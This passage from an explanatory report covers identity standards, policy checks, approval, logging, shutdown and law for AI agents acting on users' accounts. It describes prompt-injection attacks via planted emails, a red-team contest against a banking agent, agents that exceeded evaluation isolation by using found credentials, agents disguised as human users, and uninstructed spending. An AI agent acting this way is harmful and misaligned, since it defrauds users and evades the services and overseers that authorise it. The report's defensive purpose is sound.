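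That connection covers only one step. If the agent calls a gateway and the gateway calls the payment system, the payment system sees only the gateway. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF effort, addresses this with proof tokens that carry the original caller's identity along with the request. The tokens work much like DPoP. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE together as production-ready, and report that the payments company Block runs both with OAuth. In August, NIST listed WIMSE among emerging standards. NIST's more cautious label suits a drafter better, because as of April 2026 the security section of one proposal to the WIMSE group, which combines these pieces for agents, contained only a note that it still had to be written.

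Workload identity is also limited to confirming that the expected software is running, and no later version will change that. The software may still be acting on malicious instructions it has just read, such as those in the email about the miles.

### Inside the airline, and through the Model Context Protocol

A booking request passes through several of the airline's internal systems, such as those for seats, payments and miles. If the airline's gateway checks the token and the internal systems trust every request it forwards, a fault in one of them can still cause miles to be transferred. Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, let the gateway issue a short-lived internal token that records the user, the agent and the purpose of the original request. The miles system would then reject a transfer if the recorded purpose was to book a flight.

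The agent may reach the airline through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of a private interface. MCP uses OAuth 2.1 rather than its own login system. OAuth 2.1 is a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with its later security fixes and drops two older methods, including the one in which a program collects and submits the user's password.

This secures the connection to the airline's MCP server, but a server usually offers several tools. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that logs in to a server gets access to all its tools without a check for each one, and a tool call carries no link back to the consent that justified it. An airline that offers flight search, booking and miles transfers on one server must therefore add its own check on every call. NIST also points out that MCP lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, which someone could exploit to obtain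 her password. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but that does not prevent a badly built agent from doing so.

| Standard | What it adds for the travel agent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Login and consent at the airline, then a token | Finished (2012); version 2.1 is a draft |
| Token exchange | Separate identities for user and agent | Finished (2020) |
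| DPoP | A copied token is useless without the agent's key | Finished (2023) |
| RAR | Price, number and time limits in the permission | Finished (2023) |
| SPIFFE | A short-lived identity for the running program | Published, in production use |
| WIMSE | The caller's identity across several steps | Draft |
| Transaction Tokens | The original purpose, inside the airline's systems | Draft |
| MCP authorisation | OAuth for an agent's connection to tools | Published, but relies on draft OAuth 2.1 |

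A standard can cite the finished entries today, but companies have been slow to use them. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

### NIST's project and its ten tenets

The largest public effort to assemble these parts is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed such a project for agents in February 2026. The paper lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the candidate standards and includes basic questions for readers, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. This consultation was separate from the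 one on agent security that drew about 80 filings in March.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. He also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre begins such work.

The responses appear to have changed the project's scope. The concept paper covered agents inside companies and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. By the autumn NIST had decided to cover consumer agents too, which brings the Lisbon trip into scope. NCCoE now takes comments continuously, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

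*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), co-written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the non-profit MITRE, set out ten principles for such systems on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter should record its actions.

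NIST intends the tenets to work together. To guard against a confused deputy, for example, it combines delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk of the transaction, so an agent that checks flight times needs lighter controls than one that buys tickets.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Going by the standards above, a single agent at a single airline can already have its own identity and access that is narrow, short-lived and revocable. Tracing an action back to the person who started it works with one agent but becomes unreliable with several. None of the standards in the table provides a tamper-evident record.

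The tenets are also too general to test. An auditor cannot check that access is "revocable" until somebody specifies how quickly it must end, for example within ten minutes of the user withdrawing permission. The final product, a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series with example architectures and build details, should help, but it will not certify systems.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the travel agent hands the fare search to a second agent, which hands payment to a third. Each should pass on less authority than it received, a rule engineers call scope attenuation. The travel agent, which may spend 600 euros, might let the second agent hold one fare and the third pay exactly 410 euros for it.

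No production-ready standard lets the airline verify this. Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons. First, no widely used token format contains a chain of delegations that a service can check cryptographically. Second, services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so the airline cannot automatically determine whether "pay for held fare" at one company is narrower than "book travel" at another.

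Token exchange comes close to solving the first problem. A token can list earlier agents, nested inside the `act` field. But the standard lets a service base its decision only on the user and the current agent, and the earlier names are informational. The airline could learn that three agents took part and still have no approved way to refuse the request on the grounds that the second agent exceeded its authority.

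Until a better format exists, a standard can limit delegation between agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe the October 2025 guidance on agents from Singapore's cyber agency as prohibiting agents from delegating privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. For the travel agent, a standard could require any agent that needs access to the airline to get its own token from the airline, with the user's approval. The user would have to answer another prompt, and the rule would be unworkable for an agent that launches dozens of helpers, but no handover would go unverified.

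### Agents from another organisation

When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation also has to decide which login services to trust. Inside one company, a single login service issues every identity. But an airline that receives a token from a travel company's login service has no prior reason to trust that service, no agreed way to interpret the token's permissions, and no way to check whether the user approved.

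The delegated login avoids this because the airline issues the token itself, after its own customer logs in. However, every maker must register with every airline. A small maker would face hundreds of registrations, and an airline that dislikes intermediaries could refuse to register them.

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent introduces itself by publishing a card that lists its name, skills and login requirements. Its operator can sign the card so that recipients can detect changes made in transit. But operators write their own cards, and no outside party confirms that the contents are true. A signature therefore proves that the card came from whoever holds the key, who may be a fraudster.

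### Consumer agents that look like their users

Everything so far assumes that the agent openly identifies itself to the airline. The traffic at the telecoms carrier instead posed as an ordinary browser. John Fiske, who chairs a group on identity risk at the industry body Kantara, ranks agents that pass for human users among the biggest risks.

At an October 2026 conference of the login standards body FIDO, Dominic Forrest of iProov said that even when a service receives a valid passkey, the cryptographic replacement for a password, it cannot tell whether a person or an agent approved the request. His company sells face verification and proposes checking for a live face as proof of a person's approval, since an agent would have difficulty supplying one. FIDO is working on credentials that link agents to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

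Identity standards can give honest agents a way to prove what they are, but they can't force dishonest agents to identify themselves. The airline's policy therefore has to give agents' makers a reason to identify them, for example by letting identified agents book flights while limiting how fast unidentified traffic can search. If the airline blocks every agent that identifies itself, as United's ban would, makers have a reason to build agents that look human.

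### Extending old standards or starting again

According to Galluzzo, the people who responded to NIST disagree about whether standards for agents should be evolutionary or revolutionary, and more of them favor the evolutionary approach. NIST favors it too, as do Khoury and Cerda, whose *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* strongly supports applying OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards to agents.

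Otsuka and colleagues want to design agent identity from first principles. They argue that human identity rests on a persistent body that nobody can copy, whereas operators can clone an agent, reset it or change its instructions, and the agent may act differently on the same input. A credential that verifies what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee what it will do. Fiske's group at Kantara tried to extend its risk framework for human identities to agents and found that agents needed a separate one, which supports part of this argument.

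Agents' unpredictability is a weaker argument for a new identity format than it seems. A login has never guaranteed what a person would do next, which is why a bank gives a new clerk a transaction limit and a supervisor as well as a password. Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to check each action, and a new identity format would not remove that need. One reader who commented on NIST's August post, arguing against extension, similarly wrote that permissions control an agent's reach and not what it does with that reach. That is true, but it would be just as true of permissions in a new system.

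A better argument is that agents can be copied. Two thousand copies of the travel agent may run under one registration, and the airline cannot tell which of them misbehaved. SPIFFE already distinguishes running copies inside the maker's systems, but a way to pass that information to the airline is still missing. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a proposal to put a fingerprint of the model and software version into the agent's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates that identity. This would not stop an attack through a planted email, but it might be very useful for certification, because a certificate could then apply only to the version the laboratory tested.

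The argument for starting afresh is strongest for chains that cross organisations. Another commenter, from the company Hushmesh, argued that whoever accepts an agent's identity also relies on its operator's staff, key storage and infrastructure, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents combine. Hushmesh has an interest in this argument because it is building an alternative, but the dependencies do accumulate. It is unclear whether a new design would avoid this. Otsuka and colleagues identify two obstacles, the lack of a chain format and the lack of a common vocabulary. Supporters of a new design would also have to supply both, and would first have to persuade every airline to replace its login system.

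Extension is therefore probably the better choice for anyone drafting a standard now, provided the standard does not require today's formats. For example, an OAuth token can satisfy the requirement "The service shall be able to determine from each request the user, the agent and the limits of its authority" this year, and a different design could satisfy it later.

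## Controlling each action: policy checks, human approval, records and shutdown

An airline that can identify the user, the agent and the agent's limits from every request still has to decide whether to carry out that request. A valid token shows that the user gave this agent some authority over flight bookings, but not that she wants this flight on this date, and the agent may have changed its plan several times since she approved. One commenter on NIST's August post about agent identity wrote that even when every identity is known and each authorisation is valid, an organisation can still lose track of whether the agent is acting within the authority it first received.

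Something outside the model therefore has to check each action when the agent proposes it. The model can't do this reliably, because instructions in an email that lead it to propose an action can also lead it to approve that action.

### Three requests to the airline

A policy check is a program that sits between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, such as booking a flight for 180 euros. Before the call runs, the program compares its details with written rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. It records the request and the decision. The program contains no model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

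The rules for the Lisbon trip could be this short:

```
allow    search flights
allow    book flight    if price <= 600 euros, no earlier booking, before 9 December 12:00
refer    book flight    if price > 600 euros, no earlier booking, before 9 December 12:00
refuse   everything else
```

Suppose the agent first asks to book a 180-euro fare. The program allows it and counts one booking, so a second request for the same fare would fail.

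Suppose instead that the cheap seats are sold out and the agent asks for a 900-euro fare. Refusing would be safe, but the user might miss her meeting, and only she knows whether the meeting is worth 900 euros. The program asks her on her phone, and the agent waits. If she doesn't answer before the mandate ends, the program refuses the purchase.

The third request is to change the contact address in her airline profile. A planted email may have contained the instruction, or the agent may have been trying to get the booking confirmation sent somewhere it can read. The change costs nothing, so no spending limit catches it, and the agent's token may even permit it if the airline groups contact details under "manage bookings". But whoever controls the new address receives the password-reset link. The last line of the rules blocks the change even though no one foresaw it, which a list of forbidden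 actions could not do.

Where the policy program runs matters as much as its rules. If it runs inside the agent's software, it can check actions in every tool, including the mailbox, but the airline has to trust the agent's maker to have switched it on. If the airline runs it, it covers only actions at the airline, but nobody on the agent's side can skip it. A standard that can require only one of these checks should require the airline's. The OpenID Foundation has published an interface, AuthZEN, that lets a service get a decision from a separate policy program, so the airline would not have to rebuild its booking system whenever the rules change.

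### A contest with a banking agent

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test of this kind of check against live attackers. Participants in an online contest tried to talk an AI banking agent into transfers it should not make, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. A policy program checked every transfer the agent proposed and had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions by March 2026.

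On the easiest level, the rules allowed almost any recipient and large sums, so the model was effectively the only defence. Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts the model never proposed a transfer, and the program allowed all but five of the rest. On the hardest level, which used the same model and interface but strict rules, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

The zero is weak evidence because the strict rules gave the agent no permitted actions and a limit of zero dollars, so a program that refused everything would have scored just as well. (Elsewhere Uchibeke describes the same level as permitting transfers to listed recipients, which is hard to reconcile with a zero limit.) The contest does show that persuading the model did not help attackers get past the program, and neither did the malformed requests some of them sent. It does not show that an agent can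 do useful work under rules that also stop attackers. A better test would allow honest transfers and count both those completed and the attacks stopped. PCAS, another system Uchibeke describes, comes closer. It raised agents' compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

Participants also chose their own levels, the contest covered only banking, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out.

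For someone drafting a standard, the gaps in the software matter more than the contest. Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so several small transfers could together exceed a limit that each one stays under. It has no rules for agents that delegate to other agents. The specification includes an option to refer a request to a person, but the company has not built it, so referring the 900-euro fare would need extra code. Uchibeke proposes a clause, which a standard could adopt almost unchanged, that any call without a valid decision be refused. This would cover outages of the policy program, provided the standard also removes the operator's option to let calls through during them.

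### When to ask the user

The best argument for human approval is that rules cover only the situations someone anticipated. A person can decide whether a meeting is worth the fare, and her approval leaves evidence that she agreed. NVIDIA's security guidance, which Uchibeke cites, recommends a new confirmation for each dangerous action.

NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn that relying too heavily on approval causes consent fatigue. They compare it to attacks that flood a victim's phone with login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, and the record of their approvals then no longer proves that they decided anything. If the travel agent asked its user about each of thirty steps and the change of address came twenty-third, she would probably approve it. Fisher and Galluzzo don't measure how quickly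 this happens, and they concede that standards to govern it may not exist. Biometric Update reports that Galluzzo repeated the warning at the FIDO conference in October.

Three remedies are available, and they fail in different places.

| Remedy | What the user does for the Lisbon trip | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of rare, high-impact steps only | Confirms the 900-euro fare, never a search | Somebody has to pick the steps, and a step they missed goes through without a question |
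| Pre-approved plan | Approves the whole sequence once, before it starts | The agent meets an obstacle that the plan didn't foresee |
| Signed payment mandate | Signs limits that the airline and the card's issuer can check | It covers purchases and nothing else |

Fisher and Galluzzo call the second remedy "flight plans". AI model providers are developing these plans, which can also keep sensitive information out of the prompt. For most consumer tasks a plan seems the best default, with separate approval for steps that depart from it, cannot be reversed, or change who controls the account. The approval screen should take its details from the airline, because a hijacked agent that writes the question itself can describe the change of address as "confirm your booking details".

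### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is the most detailed public design for the third remedy. Google wrote it. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user absent goes roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy (one flight to Lisbon) and one for how it may pay (up to 600 euros, this card). Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
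2. A trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows her the terms. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs.
3. She leaves. The agent finds the 180-euro fare, and the airline sends it a signed checkout.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly that checkout with its own key.
5. Her wallet or bank compares the payment mandate with her limits and releases a payment credential for this purchase only. The airline compares the checkout with its own mandate and takes the payment.
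6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

All the checks must run in fixed code, even if a company uses a model to talk to the agent. Each party sees only the limits it needs to check. For a fare outside the mandate, AP2's *Flow Examples* include an error that lets the airline or the wallet bring the user back to approve that particular purchase.

The design has weaknesses that a standard would need to address. The agent drafts the mandates, so a hijacked agent can draft a bad one, and the user has to notice it on the trusted screen. In one variant, the agent provider's key signs in place of the user's, so the airline has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed. To prevent double spending, the protocol forbids the agent to present a second mandate until the first has been rejected. This relies on the agent, the one party the designers call a potential attacker,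 so the wallet should count purchases as well. Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one agent to another.

### What FIDO and the card networks have published

None of this is a finished industry standard yet. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. It also announced new work on agent payments in a group that Mastercard and Visa members chair. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google. According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how a user's consent is created and passed along, and Verifiable Intent defines how a bank or merchant can verify it afterwards. Both groups are still developing their specifications, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. A drafter can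 cite AP2 version 0.2 as a published protocol, but there is no FIDO standard for agent payments.

EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework on 1 September and took comments until the end of that month. The framework addresses spending limits that cover several purchases, which a signature on a single purchase can't enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first purchase, for 70 dollars, and the next two are within the limit, but a fourth may exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services" where shops, banks and networks could register the shopper's instruction and look up how much of the allowance remains. A later publication may set out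 a common way to mark payments made by agents.

Companies are already releasing their own controls while these standards are still drafts. Mastercard sells Agent Pay, which checks that the buyer authorised the agent, and Shopify's checkout uses it. In The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive says volumes are not yet significant. The company also does not endorse one-time card numbers, the method Meta's Muse uses, as a lasting solution. Mastercard has its own product to sell, but the objection has some merit, since a one-time number can cap a payment without recording what the user wanted to buy.

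### What the log must contain, and who keeps it

If a user complains that somebody tried to change her address, a useful log entry gives the time, the user, the agent and its specific running copy, the consent it relied on, the exact request with the old and new address, the rule applied, and the outcome. If she approved something, the entry should also record what her screen showed. The log should include refused requests too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

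CISA's August 2026 logging guidance for federal agencies is a good source of testable wording. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), a connected log can still be useless if its data arrives too late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. The federal baseline is six months of searchable records and a year of retrievable ones. CISA also treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, so an agent's own account of what it did cannot serve as the log.

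NIST's tenets require a log that the agent cannot alter, but a company still has to keep that log. The agent's maker should not be the only keeper, because it is a party to any dispute. The airline should keep its own record, with a shared reference number so that an investigator can match the two, and the user should get a copy she can read. AP2 produces signed evidence that the agent, the merchant and the payment companies may each hold, but the protocol sets no retention period and no procedure for retrieving the evidence. A standard has to set both. It also has to specify what to leave out of the log, because a complete log of an agent that reads mail would duplicate the mailbox. Recording which message the agent opened, without its text, is usually enough until an incident requires more.

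### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

If the user withdraws consent while the agent is comparing fares and the airline only refuses the next renewal, the current token works for up to ten more minutes, unless the airline checks every request against a list of withdrawn consents. A policy program removes this delay. Uchibeke's software, for example, first checks whether the agent's authorisation is still active, so a suspended agent's next call fails. Stopping the agent cannot undo a ticket purchase or its access to mail it has already read, so a standard should also require the agent to report what it finished and what is still pending.

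Stopping an agent is harder when it has delegated work to another. If the travel agent has passed the payment to a second agent, that agent holds its own token, and the token-exchange standard does not require that withdrawing the first token also withdraws the second. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May said isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services, and called for containment based on what the agent is authorised to do. The airline could do this by putting the same consent number in every token derived from the user's approval, then refusing all tokens with that number. This covers only the airline's tokens, so the mail provider and the hotel would need to be told separately that the approval has been withdrawn.

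Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue every key, service account and delegation token before an incident, and to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking their own operations. For consumer agents, this means the maker must record every service and helper that holds authority under a given consent, and notify each of them when the user withdraws that consent.

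### How a definition decides what gets reported

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten incident practices for AI laboratories, which cover some of the same controls. The practices span five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to a summary in the National Law Review, operators should automatically shut down affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials an agent has accessed, and preserve rejected tool calls and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

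All of this depends on the term "SI control incident", which means significant *uninstructed* actions by an agent that compromise limits its operator has set. Because the agencies count prompt injection as an instruction, harm from a consumer agent's uninstructed action could qualify, while similar harm caused by prompt injection would not.

| What happens | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
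| A planted email makes the agent transfer 40,000 miles | No | An attacker directed the action |
| The agent spends 40,000 miles on its own initiative to stay under 600 euros | Probably | Nobody told it to, and it broke an implicit limit |
| An assistant books gym classes further ahead than the gym permits | Unclear | The gym set that rule, not the agent's operator |
| The agent tries to change the address unprompted, and the check refuses | Possibly a "near-miss" | The attempt failed, but the risk was real |

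In the first two rows, the user has lost the same miles. When she complains, the airline cannot tell the two cases apart, because the planted email is in her mailbox and not in the airline's systems. A duty to report control incidents would therefore begin only once an investigation had found the cause. The agencies note that the ordinary federal definition of a cybersecurity incident still applies alongside theirs, but that definition depends largely on a lack of lawful authority. The agent in the first row had a valid login, so a company could argue that the theft fits neither definition. A standard for account access would do better to define an incident by its effect, such as a transfer or an account change the user did not authorise, and let the company fill in the cause later.

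### The layer missing from the monitoring practice

Under the practices, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this list omits identity, meaning logins, OAuth grants and API tokens. Parnes also argues that logs from the system receiving the agent's requests are independent evidence. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a security company that sells detection and response for cloud services, and so has a commercial interest in pointing out the omission.

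One reply is that the agencies were writing for a different setting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA described the target as pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards, and an agent in a sealed test should have no accounts to misuse. Another is that the practices cover identity elsewhere. They call for least privilege, revoking credentials and notifying affected parties, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to the federal guidance on protecting tokens.

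The first reply is hard to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated in an evaluation found and used working credentials. The second reply shows that the agencies thought about credentials before and after an incident, but Parnes's complaint is about noticing an incident. Without a record of which credentials an agent has accessed, an operator cannot revoke them.

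The complaint applies even more strongly to agents that act on users' accounts. The airline can't see the model, its software or the host, because all of them belong to the maker. If a thief copies the travel agent's token and uses it from another machine, the maker may see nothing unusual even if it monitors all four layers, because the agent never made the request. The misuse would appear only in the airline's record of token use, so a standard should require the airline to keep that record and raise an alert when someone uses a token after it has been withdrawn or with the wrong key.

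## Finding the rules that already apply

Some of what a drafter might want to require is already law. Most of that law predates AI agents and never mentions them, so searching statute books for "agent" finds little. It works better to start from the Lisbon trip and ask who does what:

1. List everything the agent does, reads and connects to, and everyone it affects. Nannini, Smith and colleagues, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), call this inventory the agent provider's foundational compliance task.
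2. Name the actors. The *model maker* trains the model. The *agent provider* builds the travel agent on it and offers it under its own name. A *deploying organisation* uses an agent for its own work, as an employer might for office travel. The *relying services* are the airline, the mail provider and the card issuer. The *user* owns the accounts. One company can fill several roles.
3. For each actor, ask four questions. Does it put software on the market that product law covers? Does it decide how anyone uses personal data? Does it move money or check who is paying? Does its own industry have special rules, like the confirmation about dangerous goods at check-in?
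4. For each rule, check whether it is binding and since when.

### European Union

The AI Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. When an agent is built on another company's model, the model maker and the agent provider therefore each have their own duties. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers an agent under its own name is a provider, even if the agent is free and the company is outside the EU. People who use an agent privately are not "deployers" under the Act. On the Lisbon trip, nobody has a deployer's duties, but the user's employer would if it ran the agent.

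The Act's requirements on cybersecurity, human oversight and logging apply only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not booking flights. Two agents with the same software and the same access to a mailbox can therefore be subject to very different requirements. According to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's guidelines on classification, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by excluding such uses in its terms of service. Splitting the work among several agents does not help either, because the draft guidelines assess them end to end, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

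The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed the EU AI Act's timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| AI Act duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
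| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the supporting European standards are late. High-risk systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that. An agent whose provider keeps replacing the model may soon lose this exemption.

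The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies to the travel agent. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* reads the Commission's draft as including agents that act autonomously for users, so an agent that phones a hotel should tell the receptionist that it is AI. But the duty is owed only to natural persons. Read literally, the Act does not require an agent to identify itself to a website, which is what Amazon wanted Muse to do.

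The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software and any remote processing by its maker that the software needs to work. An agent installed on a phone falls under it, but one used only through a website probably does not. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours. The main duties, such as secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. For the travel agent, this law will matter more than the AI Act's cybersecurity article.

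The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Its exemption for household activities covers the user but not the companies that process data for her. The travel agent's provider must have a legal basis for reading her mail, which also contains her correspondents' data. It must collect no more data than the task needs, keep that data secure, and generally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Reading a whole mailbox to find one hotel confirmation is hard to reconcile with the limit on collection, so EU law already contains something close to least privilege.

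Payment law is the hardest for agents to comply with. Since September 2019, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, meaning two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online purchases, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If a user authorises "up to 600 euros, any airline" and her agent buys a 410-euro ticket while she is asleep, the purchase does not clearly satisfy this requirement. The card issuer must then ask her again or find an exemption. A signed mandate like those in AP2 would give the issuer better evidence, but it would not remove the requirement. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive, so drafters will need to check which text is in force.

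### United States

NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary. Binding federal duties come mainly from older laws on payments, consumer protection and computer access.

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so a provider that advertised a 600-euro limit but relied on the model to enforce it could face a claim. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover bank accounts and debit cards, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. These last two laws weren't written for software that shops, but both matter a good deal when money goes missing.

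The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so users rely on narrower laws. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action of 27 November 2026 that accuses the AI company Perplexity of violating federal and Californian communications-privacy laws. The plaintiffs allege that after they switched off access to their browsing history, Perplexity's browser, Comet, sent the company the full address of each page they visited. No court has ruled on the allegation.

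### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. It asks organisations to do four things:

- choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment;
- name the people who are accountable and the points at which a person must approve;
- test the agent, restrict it to approved services and monitor it;
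- tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it.

For the Lisbon trip, this means limiting the agent's access to the mailbox, putting the airline on an approved list, and requiring confirmation before payment. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but the organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. The binding rules are mainly in the Personal Data Protection Act and the Computer Misuse Act. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, so it gives the airline little help in deciding whether to admit other people's agents.

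### United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The UK GDPR and the Payment Services Regulations 2017 impose duties similar to the EU's. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

*China* regulates AI by type of service. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content on 1 September 2025. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 matters more for account access, because it classes financial account data as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it. A single "I agree" covering both the mailbox and the bank would therefore not be enough.

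*South Korea's* AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI, and they have heavier duties for "high-impact" uses such as loan screening. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The travel agent would need to give users the notice but would probably have few other duties under the act.

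Japan's AI promotion law took full effect on 1 September 2025 and contains no penalties. Ministries also publish voluntary guidelines for businesses. The binding duties come from the Act on the Protection of Personal Information and the computer-access law.

| Requirement | EU | United States | Singapore | UK, China, South Korea, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect personal data | Binding | Binding in part | Binding | Binding |
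| No unauthorised access to computers | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Do not mislead consumers | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Binding | Some states only | Voluntary | Binding in South Korea; labelling of content in China |
| Refund unauthorised payments | Binding | Binding | Mostly official guidelines | Binding in the UK; varies elsewhere |
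| Limit the agent to what its task needs | Indirectly, through the GDPR | Voluntary | Voluntary | Indirectly, through data law |
| Human oversight and logs | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | High-impact uses in South Korea |
| Agent identifies itself to the relying service | Only licensed firms using payment accounts | No general duty | Voluntary | As in the EU for the UK; no general duty elsewhere |

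Data protection rules and bans on unauthorised access and misleading consumers are binding everywhere in some form. The controls specific to agents are mostly voluntary, so a new standard would add most by covering permissions and identification.

### When the user says yes and the platform says no

All these countries forbid unauthorised access to a computer, but they disagree on who can authorise it. If the user has let the travel agent into her airline account and the airline objects, the agent may be authorised in one country but not in another.

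The main test in the United States is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Comet, Perplexity's browser, has an optional AI Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity also chose not to send a user-agent string (a label attached to each web request) that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

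Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that a federal judge barred Perplexity's Comet Assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site on 9 March 2026. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had permission from customers but not from Amazon.

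Perplexity appealed, arguing that its computers had never connected to Amazon's because the user's own browser made the connection. It said the Assistant was software with no intent of its own, comparable to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant navigates the shop by itself under direction from Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that case lets a platform revoke a third party's access even where users shared their credentials voluntarily.

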